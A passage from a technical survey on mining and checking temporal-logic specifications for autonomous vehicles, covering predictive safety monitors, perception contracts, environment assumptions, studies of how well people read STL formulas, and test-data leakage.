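where Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula contains no definition of a pedestrian and refers to real positions, not to what the tracker reports. In a simulator that provides the true distances, a network that ignores a car 4 m ahead would violate the formula for any Δ above 4 m, even if the tracker had dropped the car. *Safety*, a textbook chapter, gives a more general reason for this approach. Safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, so nobody can assure it by analysing the learned model alone.

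The vehicle's requirement doesn't automatically become a requirement for the network. Seshia and colleagues have used system-level formulas to derive constraints on the network's inputs, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. Someone also has to choose Δ, and if engineers took it from the smallest distances in recorded traffic, the requirement would again depend on how the recorded drivers behaved.

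## Can a requirement on the whole vehicle supply the labels?

A simulator records true distances, so a monitor can label each simulated run by checking it against an engineer's vehicle-level requirement. Runs that violate the requirement become the negative examples. A miner then searches for a second formula that classifies the runs the same way but uses only observable variables, such as the output of the car's camera software. The labels come from the engineer's requirement rather than the network's training data, so the approach avoids the circularity problem at this point.

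Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, used this approach to predict violations before they happen.

### From true quantities to sensor readings

Each simulator run has a complete trace of true quantities, σ, which the sensors turn into an observable trace, Ω(σ). Different runs can produce the same observable trace, for example when they differ only in an obstacle that the camera can't see. Ideally, the mined formula would accept an observable trace exactly when every run that could have produced it satisfies the requirement. Nesterini and colleagues consider this too strict because such a formula would reject most traces. For example, a recording of an empty road could also come from a run with a hidden hazard.

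They therefore look for the formula with the lowest total penalty for two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a safe run that the formula rejects, and a missed violation is an unsafe run that it accepts. To make the formula predictive, they label each run based on all of its steps but remove the last 100 simulation steps from the observable trace. For a run of 1,000 steps, the formula must predict the label from the first 900.

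### Making rare failures count

Most runs of a working system are safe. If 15% are unsafe, the formula "true", which accepts every run as safe, misclassifies only that 15%. A miner that minimises the overall error rate may therefore return it.

Nesterini and colleagues calculate a separate cost for each kind of mistake. For missed violations, it is the sum of three terms:

- the share of unsafe runs that the formula accepts
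- half the average absolute robustness of those runs, which makes confident mistakes more expensive
- a penalty of 2 if the share is above 70%.

The penalty for false alarms works the same way for safe runs. The signals are rescaled to between 0 and 1, which keeps the robustness term at or below ½. The table shows the effect for 1,700 safe and 300 unsafe runs, without the robustness terms.

| Formula | False alarms | Missed violations | Overall error | Cost |
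|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every run | 0 | 300 | 15% | 3 |
| Rejects every run | 1,700 | 0 | 85% | 3 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 340 | 30 | 18.5% | 0.3 |

The last formula has a higher error rate than "true" but a far lower cost, because it detects 270 of the 300 unsafe runs.

This cost also determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed violation. Here a missed violation adds 1/300 and a false alarm adds 1/1,700, so one missed violation counts as much as 5.7 false alarms. If only 100 of the 2,000 runs were unsafe, a missed violation would count as much as 19 false alarms. The ratio depends on how often the simulator produced failures, which has little to do with how harmful they are. The general version of the problem allows other costs, and an engineer would want to choose this ratio deliberately.

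### Simulated annealing and voting

The user supplies a grammar of the predicates and operators a formula may contain. In the experiments, the grammar allowed everything in STL except "until", with at most seven operators and predicates per formula. The search starts with a random template and fits its numbers using Powell's method, which doesn't need derivatives. It then replaces a random part of the template, fits the numbers again and compares the cost function's values before and after the change.

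The search uses simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. A formula with a lower cost than the current candidate always replaces it. A formula whose cost is higher by Δ replaces it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. For Δ = 0.1, this probability is 82% at T = 0.5 but only 14% at T = 0.05. The search can therefore leave a poor local optimum early on, and later it rarely accepts a worse formula. It stops when the cost is at most 0.05 or after 50 iterations.

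Because the search is random, it can return a different formula each time. Nesterini and colleagues mine ten formulas, each from a different batch of 200 runs, and combine them in two ways. One method adds up the ten robustness values and predicts a violation unless the total is positive. The other uses the prediction of the formula with the largest absolute robustness.

Suppose three formulas have robustness values of 0.02, 0.03 and −0.4. A majority vote would label the run safe, while summing the values or taking the sign of the one with the largest absolute value would label it a violation. With 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4, the two robustness methods disagree, because the sum is positive but the value with the largest absolute value is negative. Both methods treat robustness as a measure of confidence, which is a rough approximation, since a formula can have a large margin simply because its signal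 varies a lot.

### Following a car and avoiding traffic cones

In the lead-follower task, a simulated car uses a camera to follow a black car past a roadside box. Dark objects can confuse the vision software, so the follower sometimes steers into the box. The requirement is G(d > 5 ∧ d < 15), where d is the true distance between the cars in metres. The upper limit catches runs in which the follower loses the lead car, typically because it has hit something. Nesterini and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a follower that stopped safely 16 m behind the lead car would still be labelled unsafe.

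In the second task, the car has to change lanes before it reaches three traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. The requirement is that it always stays more than 0.75 m from the cones. Each task had 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs. About 15% of the lead-follower runs and 5% of the cone runs were unsafe.

The table compares the two voting methods with three earlier ones. "Detected" is the share of unsafe test runs for which the method predicted a violation. Results for the voting methods are averages over ten repetitions.

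| Method | Lead-follower: accuracy | Detected | F1 | Cones: accuracy | Detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total robustness | 0.95 | 77% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 96% | 0.83 |
| Largest robustness | 0.95 | 77% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Vote of ordinary decision trees | 0.83 | 0% | 0 | 0.94 | 4% | 0.08 |
| STL decision tree | 0.83 | 0% | 0 | 0.94 | 0% | 0 |
| STL enumeration | 0.80 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.94 | 4% | 0.07 |

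The lead-follower test set contained 69 unsafe runs. Both decision-tree methods reached an accuracy of 0.83 by classifying every run as safe, and enumeration detected only two of the unsafe runs. The new ensembles detected 53 on average, with about three false alarms. In the cone task, classifying every run as safe gives slightly higher accuracy than either new ensemble, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance when failures are rare.

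The results for the cones also varied between repetitions, which the averages don't show. The test set had about 24 unsafe runs. If the total-robustness ensemble had detected 96% of them with its average precision of 0.81 in every repetition, it would have raised about five false alarms each time and had an accuracy of 0.98. Its average accuracy was 0.93, or about 28 mistakes per repetition, so some repetitions must have produced far more false alarms than others.

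The comparison isn't quite fair to the earlier methods. They need traces of equal length, so Nesterini and colleagues cut the training data into overlapping windows and labelled each window separately. The earlier methods also kept their original objectives, based on the error rate. The results are good evidence that such objectives work badly for rare failures, but an earlier method might have done much better with the new objective.

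Mining ten formulas took 16 hours for the lead-follower task and 1.3 hours for the cones, compared with 1.8 and 0.5 hours for enumeration. The F1 score stayed similar when the share of unsafe training runs changed. When the formulas predicted only 50 steps ahead, they made no mistakes on the cones, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect such a warning comes too late to avoid a crash. They give these horizons in simulation steps, not seconds, so it's hard to tell whether even a 100-step warning would leave enough time to brake.

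### Fewer than 38 black pixels

One of the formulas for the lead-follower task is

F[321,∞) G(number of black pixels < 37.6).

Nesterini and colleagues take it to mean that after at least 321 steps, the camera image must always contain fewer than 38 black pixels. They find this intuitive, because the follower shouldn't get too close to a black object.

On a finite trace, however, the formula requires much less. "From some moment on, always" is true whenever the condition holds at the last sample, because that sample can be the moment. For any trace longer than 321 steps, the formula therefore depends only on the last image. The mined formula for the cones also reduces to a condition on the last image. After Nesterini and colleagues removed a clause about a negative number of orange pixels, the formula required the second-largest box the object detector drew to have a size of at least 373.9.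 This probably means the car has recognised more than one cone.

In the crash that Nesterini and colleagues illustrate, the run ends at the impact, so the last image in the trimmed trace is from exactly 100 steps earlier. In real driving, no one knows in advance when a crash will happen, so a monitor would have to check every image. The experiment produced only one verdict per run, so its precision of 0.95 doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm during an hour of safe driving.

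The number of black pixels is also a shortcut that depends on the simulated scene, where it helps predict crashes because the vision software makes mistakes on dark boxes. On a real road, a shadow or a night sky could set off the alarm, while a white van in the car's path wouldn't. Even in the simulation, the count can rise just because the follower is keeping up with the lead car, which is black.

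The formula is more useful as an explanation, because it points engineers to the vision software's problem with dark objects, although the researchers probably suspected this problem when they let the miner use the number of black pixels. To get a monitor for real roads, they would need scenes in which black objects are often harmless and dangerous objects are often another colour.

The method also assumes deterministic sensors, meaning the same run always produces the same observable trace. With a real camera, a little glare could change the count from 39 to 36 and so change the verdict, even if the true distances stayed the same. Noise would also make safe and unsafe runs harder to tell apart, so even the best possible formula would make more mistakes. Nesterini and colleagues expect short formulas to cope with real-world noise, but they leave noisy sensors to future work.

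### Which inputs can a component handle?

A requirement on a system's output can also supply labels for its inputs. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) defines an environment assumption as an STL formula that is satisfied only by inputs that lead to an acceptable output. For example, if a component delays its input by one second and its output must be positive from 1 to 100 s, then "the input is positive from 0 to 99 s" is an environment assumption.

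The method simulates the component on sampled inputs, labels each input by the resulting output, and tries formula templates from short to long. It accepts a formula only if an automatic search finds no input that satisfies the formula and still leads to a bad output. Because the search runs a limited number of simulations, it doesn't prove that no such input exists.

In one test, the component was a model of a car's automatic transmission. The engine had to stay at or below 4,500 rpm and the car at or below 120 mph (193 km/h). From 300 throttle signals, the method took 28 seconds to learn the assumption that the throttle stays below 40.4 between times 240 and 480. This formula classified 98% of another 300 signals correctly, but it sets no limit before time 240. A driver could hold the throttle fully open until then and still satisfy it, although the engine might well exceed its limit.

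In a model of fuel control, the method learned within 14 seconds that the throttle angle must stay below 61.2. This is roughly the angle above which engineers designed the model to switch to a power mode that allows a different mixture of air and fuel.

For a third, artificial model, Mohammadinejad and colleagues knew the correct answer. The output becomes too large if one input falls below zero within 3 seconds of another. After 6,084 seconds, the method returned a formula that forbids this for 5 seconds instead of 3. The formula still had 100% test accuracy, and the researchers suggest the training data had no cases between 3 and 5 seconds. The search for counterexamples couldn't correct the mistake because it looks only for harmful inputs that the formula accepts, not harmless ones it rejects. A car with such an assumption would be safe but might hand control back to the driver unnecessarily.

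### Assuming that the network can output anything

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions on perception without using any data. It studies TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The system must keep the aircraft within 8 m of the line and its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

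Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite-state machine. In the simplest version, the aircraft is in one of three position bands (left, centre or right) and one of three heading bands. The network may output any combination of bands, however wrong. A program then excludes every sequence of estimates that leads to a violation. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on perception that guarantees safety. They prove that the modelled system is safe exactly when perception satisfies this condition.

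Suppose that the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading further right. It will leave the taxiway unless the controller turns it left. There are three estimates that make the controller turn left:

- right-hand band, heading right
- right-hand band, heading straight
- centre band, heading right.

Only the first is correct, but the other two are just as safe. The condition therefore accepts errors that don't change the controller's command in a harmful way, while an ordinary accuracy test would count them as mistakes.

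This version of the condition depends on the true position, which isn't available while the aircraft is moving. Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a stricter version that uses only the estimates and can run as a monitor. If the aircraft starts in the centre and an estimate makes it turn right, the next estimate must make it turn left, or the monitor stops the system. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft, and took 0.08 seconds to compute. With much finer position bands, the network had 303 possible outputs and the model had 92,709 states, while the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

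To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often the network reported each band for each true band. They then calculated the probability that the monitor stops the system within a given number of steps. This probability approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, but more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

According to the probabilities in their published code, the network places the aircraft in the centre 68% of the time when it is actually in the left-hand band. For an aircraft that starts in the centre and heads straight, these figures imply a probability of about 8% that the monitor stops it at the second estimate. The safety proof remains valid, but a system that stops this often would be of little use.

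The proof also depends on the model of the aircraft. In the simplest version, the aircraft moves between bands more than 5 m wide. A real aircraft moves continuously, and the proof does not cover this difference.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated values. The idea builds on *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, by Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), starts with an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves if its perception is perfect. A contract can allow an estimate only if the system stays within the invariant when the controller acts on that estimate.

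Suppose that a car brakes whenever its estimated gap is below 20 m. While it isn't braking, the true gap can shrink by at most 4 m before the next estimate, and while it is braking, the gap doesn't shrink. The invariant is a true gap of at least 12 m. When the true gap d is 16 m or more, no single estimate can bring it below 12 m. Between 12 and 16 m, the estimated gap e must be below 20 m so that the car brakes. The contract is therefore

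d ≥ 16 ∨ e < 20.

The contract allows an estimate of 60 m when the true gap is 30 m, but not an estimate of 21 m when the true gap is 15 m. The second error is more dangerous, even though it is only 6 m compared with 30 m for the first.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the real system is safe if the invariant holds with perfect perception in a model of the environment, the model includes everything the real environment can do, and the real perception system satisfies the contract. Engineers can prove the first condition with standard methods. The second fails in the example if another car cuts in 5 m ahead, because the gap then shrinks by far more than 4 m at once. The proof then doesn't apply, even if the network measures the new gap perfectly.

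The third condition can't be proved because nobody can describe mathematically which images a given situation could produce. Astorga and colleagues therefore learn a contract from a finite set of images with known true values. A decision-tree learner generates a contract that allows every estimate the network made on these images. A verification program then checks whether the contract preserves the invariant and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. The final contract provably keeps the system safe whenever the network's estimates satisfy it, but only tests can show whether they do on new images.

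Astorga and colleagues tried the method on a lane-keeping electric vehicle and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, and report that the contracts generalised well to test images. One contract compares sums of true and estimated positions and headings with thresholds such as 0.163 and 0.859. They doubt that people could easily write such conditions themselves.

A contract may not exist if the invariant is too strict. For example, one invariant required the car to move closer to the centre line at every step. Close to the line, a tiny error can place the car on the wrong side and make it steer away. Astorga and colleagues solved this by applying the invariant only when the car is far enough from the line.

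A moving car can't check its contract directly, because it doesn't know the true gap. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a program that applies the contract in reverse, inferring from an estimate a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. If a true gap of 15 m could have produced an estimate of 21 m, the car brakes.

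They tested this on simulated cruise control in different kinds of weather. In 45 scenarios, errors by the original perception system had led to safety violations. The correction prevented the violations in 33 of these scenarios (73%) and increased the average time to complete a scenario by only 2.8%. However, another neural network learned the sets of possible states from data, and Miao and colleagues suggest that the remaining 12 failures may have occurred because some of these sets didn't contain the true state.

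### Images and scenes that nobody sampled

All these methods rely on a model or simulator of the physical world, but they use sampled data at different points. Nesterini and colleagues use a simulator that supplies exact labels and also generates the camera images. If real images differ from the simulated ones, a formula can fit every label and still fail on the road. The test runs also varied in the same few ways as the training runs. In the lead-follower task, these were the colour and position of the box and the starting positions and directions of the two cars. Good test results therefore don't show how the formula would perform in rain or among other traffic.

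For the derived conditions, the main uncertainty is how images relate to the true state. Suppose a network satisfied its contract on all 11,108 images in a test set. If these were independent random samples from the road, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it violates the contract on fewer than 0.027% of images. At ten images a second, that bound still allows about one violation every six minutes. Consecutive images in a video are also very similar, so 11,108 of them provide less evidence than independent images would.

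An average over all images can also hide conditions in which a network performs badly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and estimates error probabilities for each group separately. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses data from a new environment to calculate how confident engineers can be that their model of perception still applies there. Both methods need images from the conditions being assessed.

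Labels can also come from a real car on a test track, where additional sensors measure the true positions. Astorga and colleagues recommend checking perception against its contract there. This is a stricter test than watching whether the car stays safe. If the gap is 15 m and the network estimates 21 m, the car doesn't brake, but nothing happens as long as the car ahead keeps its speed. The estimate still counts as an error under the contract, because it could have caused a safety violation if the car ahead had braked.

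## Can people tell whether a mined formula is right?

Researchers often justify mining by pointing out that a person can read a short formula but not the weights of a neural network. Fan and Kong, for instance, list extracting human-readable rules among the uses of STL mining. But a reviewer who can read G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) still has to consider all the traces that satisfy it, and decide whether any of them is dangerous, before adopting it as a requirement.

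*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for evidence that people can interpret temporal logic specifications, and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that they can. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on readers other than their own authors.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and others from formal-methods research groups. Each case showed a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification that restricted the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

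- every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- no plan can satisfy the specification
- some plans satisfy the specification but lose.

After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 of the 60 cases and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications came in three formats: a raw formula, indented English with one condition per line, and a decision tree.

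On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants preferred the English version, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications but, more worryingly, the reverse was true when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

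The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in their answers, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants with more familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The experiment can't show how much training helps, because everyone received the same introduction. Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in some restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

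### Asking people to show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to construct examples. In their game, a blue agent must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red opponent. The 55 participants decided whether a specification guaranteed a win, this time with only two possible answers.

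Two groups had to draw paths before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification, and to answer "invalid", one losing path that satisfied it. In one of these groups, a monitor rejected any path that violated the specification. A control group answered without drawing.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
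| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but didn't significantly improve their answers. But the groups were small, with about 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who had given up. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the true effect of drawing with feedback could range from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of 16.

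The paths that participants drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But on invalid specifications, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the specification. They could follow the constraints, but drawing a few winning paths doesn't show that the specification rules out losing ones. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

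In this experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval from 2023 did not clearly recur. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect on accuracy either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity as high.

Neither experiment involved driving. A safety engineer knows far more about gaps and speeds than a volunteer knows about an invented game, but this knowledge can mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies by Rick Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real-world things, the computer scientists tended to rely on everyday assumptions about those things instead of reasoning logically.

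### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied students and researchers who were learning LTL or already knew it. Common mistakes included misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and ignoring an "always" or adding one that wasn't there.

The order of nested operators is easy to misread too. Suppose that a driver repeatedly closes in on the car ahead and drops back.

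| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap d (m) | 24 | 18 | 23 | 17 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Largest gap from this moment to 2 s later | 24 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22 | | |
| Smallest gap from this moment to 2 s later | 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | | |

The formula G[0,4] F[0,2] (d ≥ 20) ("always eventually") requires every number in the third row to be at least 20. The trace satisfies it with a robustness of 2. The formula F[0,4] G[0,2] (d ≥ 20) ("eventually always") requires at least one number in the last row to be at least 20. The largest is 18, so the trace violates it with a robustness of −2.

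A reviewer who wants the gap to recover and stay recovered might approve the first formula by mistake, because "the gap always eventually reaches 20 m" sounds like a lasting recovery. The second formula isn't a stricter version of the first, because a driver who keeps 22 m for two seconds and then closes to 12 m for the rest of the recording satisfies the second but violates the first.

Without time bounds, the two formulas are equivalent on a finite recording because both depend only on the last sample. That sample is 21 m here, so both hold. On infinite traces, "eventually always" implies "always eventually" but not the reverse, so a logician used to such traces could misjudge the formulas both with and without time bounds.

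The English word "until" is also ambiguous. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two readings of "x until y". In one, x only has to hold until y becomes true, while the other also requires x to stop being true at that moment. Temporal logic uses the first reading, so a ship can satisfy the rule that ROGE found for the naval data even if its second coordinate stays above 22.46 for the rest of the recording.

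### Why short formulas can be hard to judge

Miners usually measure readability by formula length, but the two formulas above have the same length and different meanings. The formula that Nesterini and colleagues mined for black pixels has only three nodes, yet they overlooked that it depends only on the last image. A long formula can be easy to follow if it repeats a simple pattern. Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, describe a robot that gradually moves closer to a wall. Describing this in STL requires a separate "always" clause for each second, and more clauses if the time steps are finer. They find such formulas clumsy and propose a logic in which a whole path is a single building block. A plot of the permitted positions would also make the pattern obvious without shortening the formula.

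Neither experiment found that length or nesting depth significantly affected accuracy. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols in the first and 43 to 97 in the second. Length could still matter, and Siu and colleagues did see a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex specifications. But a miner that minimises length may solve only a small part of the problem. A more direct measure would be how often people other than the formula's writer correctly predict its verdict on new traces, especially traces close to the thresholds.

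### Simplifying formulas and finding idle parts

Automatic simplification replaces a formula with a shorter equivalent. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a list of such equivalences to avoid searching through duplicates. For example, F F φ means the same as F φ, and G φ ∧ G ψ means the same as G(φ ∧ ψ). The second rule doesn't hold for F ("eventually"), because φ and ψ may be true at different times.

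In STL, the time bounds have to change too, so F[0,2] F[0,3] φ becomes F[0,5] φ. Simplification can spare a reviewer some work, but it can't correct a mistake, since the new formula accepts the same traces as the old one. There is also little evidence that simplification helps readers judge a formula, since complexity had only a weak effect in the experiments.

A related check finds parts of a formula that add nothing. *STLSat* (2026) presents a method for determining whether any signal can satisfy an STL formula, and it mentions earlier work that reduced vacuity and redundancy checks to this problem. To test whether ψ is redundant in φ ∧ ψ, a solver searches for a signal that satisfies φ but violates ψ. If none exists, ψ can be removed. For instance, in G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) ∧ F[0,3] (d ≥ 10), the first part implies the second, so the second is redundant.

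The same kind of solver can detect contradictions, which the I-80 search could have returned with a good score. But it can use only the facts people give it. Nesterini and colleagues removed a condition about a negative number of orange pixels. A solver could show that this condition is impossible only if someone had specified that pixel counts can't be negative.

Some parts of a mined formula have no effect on the recorded traces but could matter in other situations. Suppose a miner returns G(d < 5 → F[0,1] brake) from traces in which the gap d never drops below 5 m. We can detect this by replacing "F[0,1] brake" with "false" and checking the traces again. If they all still satisfy the formula, the data contain no evidence about braking below 5 m. The tool should keep the braking rule and warn the reviewer that it is untested, because it may cover an emergency that the recordings lack.

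### Showing borderline traces

Example signals can reveal mistakes that these checks miss. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates a signal that satisfies a given formula. If the signal isn't what the user had in mind, they revise the formula and try again. The researchers used the tool while writing STL formulas for the critical driving scenarios in ISO 34502, an international standard, and report that it helped even the team members with a background in logic.

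Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a varied set of traces that satisfy a formula with very little robustness. For G[0,5] (d ≥ 12), one such trace might show a car 12.1 m behind another in a queue at 5 m/s, and another might show the same gap at 30 m/s. The second should make the reviewer ask why the formula ignores speed, whereas a reviewer who saw only the queue would have no reason to object to the 12 m threshold. Traces that barely violate the formula can help reveal whether it is too strict. If the reviewer sees nothing wrong with a car keeping a gap of 11.9 m in a slow queue, the threshold may be too high for slow traffic.

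Choosing traces by robustness is harder when predicates use different units. Grover and colleagues point out that a value of −20 could mean 2 cm too close to a wall or 20 degrees too cold, depending on the predicate. The choice of unit can also change which trace looks borderline. A 0.5 m margin on the gap counts as smaller than a 2 km/h margin on the speed limit, but it counts as larger when written as 50 cm. A tool should therefore pick borderline traces for each predicate separately. It should also look for traces that barely meet a deadline, because ordinary robustness doesn't measure how close a trace came to missing it.

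There is still little evidence for this aid. The users of *STL Debugger* reported their own experience with it, and Hurley and colleagues didn't test their suggestion. Participants in their study drew their own examples, and those who look only for winning paths may miss cases that a search for low robustness would find.

### Asking for labels or preferences

A reviewer can also help without reading any formula. Linard and Tůmová (2020) developed a method that learns STL formulas from the answers to two kinds of query. In a membership query, the reviewer judges whether a particular signal is acceptable. An equivalence query requires the reviewer to judge whether the current formula is exactly right and, if not, to give a signal that it misclassifies. Roy and Huang argue that non-experts can't be expected to answer equivalence queries, and the capture-the-flag results support them.

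Their own method therefore asks people only to label traces and, optionally, to answer simple questions such as whether something required is missing. Like Quivr, it discards the formulas that contradict each new label. For the next question, it picks two of the remaining formulas and generates a trace that one accepts and the other rejects, whereas Quivr selects a recorded track.

For example, suppose a robot has to deliver each object before picking up the next. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup in between. The program shows the user a trace in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. When the user rejects this trace, the program discards the first formula and every other formula that accepts the trace.

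Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas in LTL for finite traces. Starting from ten labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could generate any sequence of events, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a simulated environment. It found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million. Correct answers to the additional questions reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%.

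However, a program stood in for the user and never mislabelled a trace. One wrong label can permanently eliminate the correct formula. If a person has a 95% chance of labelling each trace correctly, and the mistakes are independent, they have only a 44% chance of getting 16 labels right. The program also had the approximate length of the target formula. Driving data adds another difficulty, because a generated trace has to look like something a real car could do.

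Labels can reveal a wrong structure as well as a wrong threshold, if a better formula is among the candidates. If none is, the labels may still show that the formulas lack a signal. For example, they may lack speed if a reviewer accepts a 12 m gap at 5 m/s but rejects the same gap at 30 m/s. A reviewer who labels video can also notice a car that the tracker dropped, which isn't possible from plots of the recorded gap.

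Pairwise preferences may be easier to give than labels, but they contain less information about which drives are acceptable. A reviewer may prefer a gap of 8 m to one of 6 m at 30 m/s and consider both unacceptable. If the formula's robustness ranks two drives in the opposite order to the reviewer, the formula may be missing a condition, or its margins may only need different weights. The preference learning method by Karagulle and colleagues adjusts such weights but takes the formula as given, so it doesn't show whether preferences can reveal a wrong formula.

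### Translating formulas back into English

Language models can now explain formulas as well as generate them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) prompts language models to explain which part of a written requirement corresponds to which part of the formula, so that non-specialists can compare the two. It also discusses a tool that draws LTL formulas as timelines, which could make the order of nested operators easier to see.

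Translating a formula into English is a good way to catch wrong signals and units. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that small errors in an operator, time interval or threshold can change a formula's meaning. In one of their examples, an altitude limit of 10,000 ft has to become 3,048 m. If someone forgot the conversion, the English translation would give the limit as 10,000 metres, and an engineer would probably notice.

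A fluent translation can also hide a mistake, for instance if the language model describes what the formula was probably meant to require instead of what it does require. One safeguard is to translate the English back into a formula independently and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Comparing their syntax trees isn't enough, because equivalent formulas can have different trees. Ye and colleagues add human checks to their automatic comparison for this reason.

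The 2023 experiment, which is the best evidence on whether English helps people judge a specification, found no significant benefit. According to Siu and colleagues, participants in a study by Greenman and colleagues tended to translate LTL into English well. People may therefore be able to paraphrase a formula correctly and still overlook a dangerous trace that it accepts.

### Who should review, and how

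Drivers can label clips without learning any logic, although they may share the bad habits of the drivers in the recordings. For questions that need a formula, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives laypeople drop-down menus with a fixed pattern, which they can use to search for particular behaviour by an AI agent, for example in simulated highway driving. The researchers considered full temporal logic too hard to teach them.

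Logicians are better able to check whether a formula matches its English description. But they may not know that rain doubles the braking distance, and their answers should be checked too, given how confident the experts in the first experiment were. Safety engineers know the hazards, so they should look for dangerous driving that the formula accepts. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people trained to find loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. No experiment has yet compared these groups on driving specifications.

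Training might help all of them. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes. *Tempus fugit* (2026) is a computer game that teaches people to read temporal logic, but its designers haven't studied how well players learn from it. Both teach what formulas mean, but a reviewer also needs practice finding cases where a formula holds and the result is bad.

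Precise mined numbers, such as the truck classifier's headway threshold of 2.05 seconds, may make a weak formula look trustworthy. Neither experiment tested whether such numbers make people more likely to approve a specification. Even without such an effect, a lenient reviewer can approve more bad formulas than good ones. Suppose a miner returns 10 good formulas and 40 bad ones, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good and 60% of the bad. The reviewer has then approved 8 good formulas and 24 bad ones, so three-quarters of the approved formulas are bad.

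Siu and colleagues recommend testing a different kind of question, in which reviewers must pick the valid specification from several, so they can't approve everything. A company could also measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing in formulas with known faults, such as swapped operators or a missing speed condition, and counting how many of these the reviewers reject.

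## How is a mined formula tested against new data and simulation?

A reviewer can consider only a limited number of traces, but a computer can evaluate a formula on thousands of recordings that were not used to mine it and can search a simulator for a run that violates it.

### Keeping the test traces separate

Researchers usually set aside some recordings for testing before they start mining. How they divide the data matters because many miners work on overlapping windows. Suppose a program cuts each drive into 20-second windows that start one second apart, then randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing. The closest approach in the dataset normally lies in 20 different windows. If any of them is in the training set, a tight minimum-gap formula allows for that approach, and no test window can violate it. The chance that all 20 end up in the test set is 0.2²⁰, or about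 one in 95 trillion, so the formula would almost certainly pass even if it described other drives badly.

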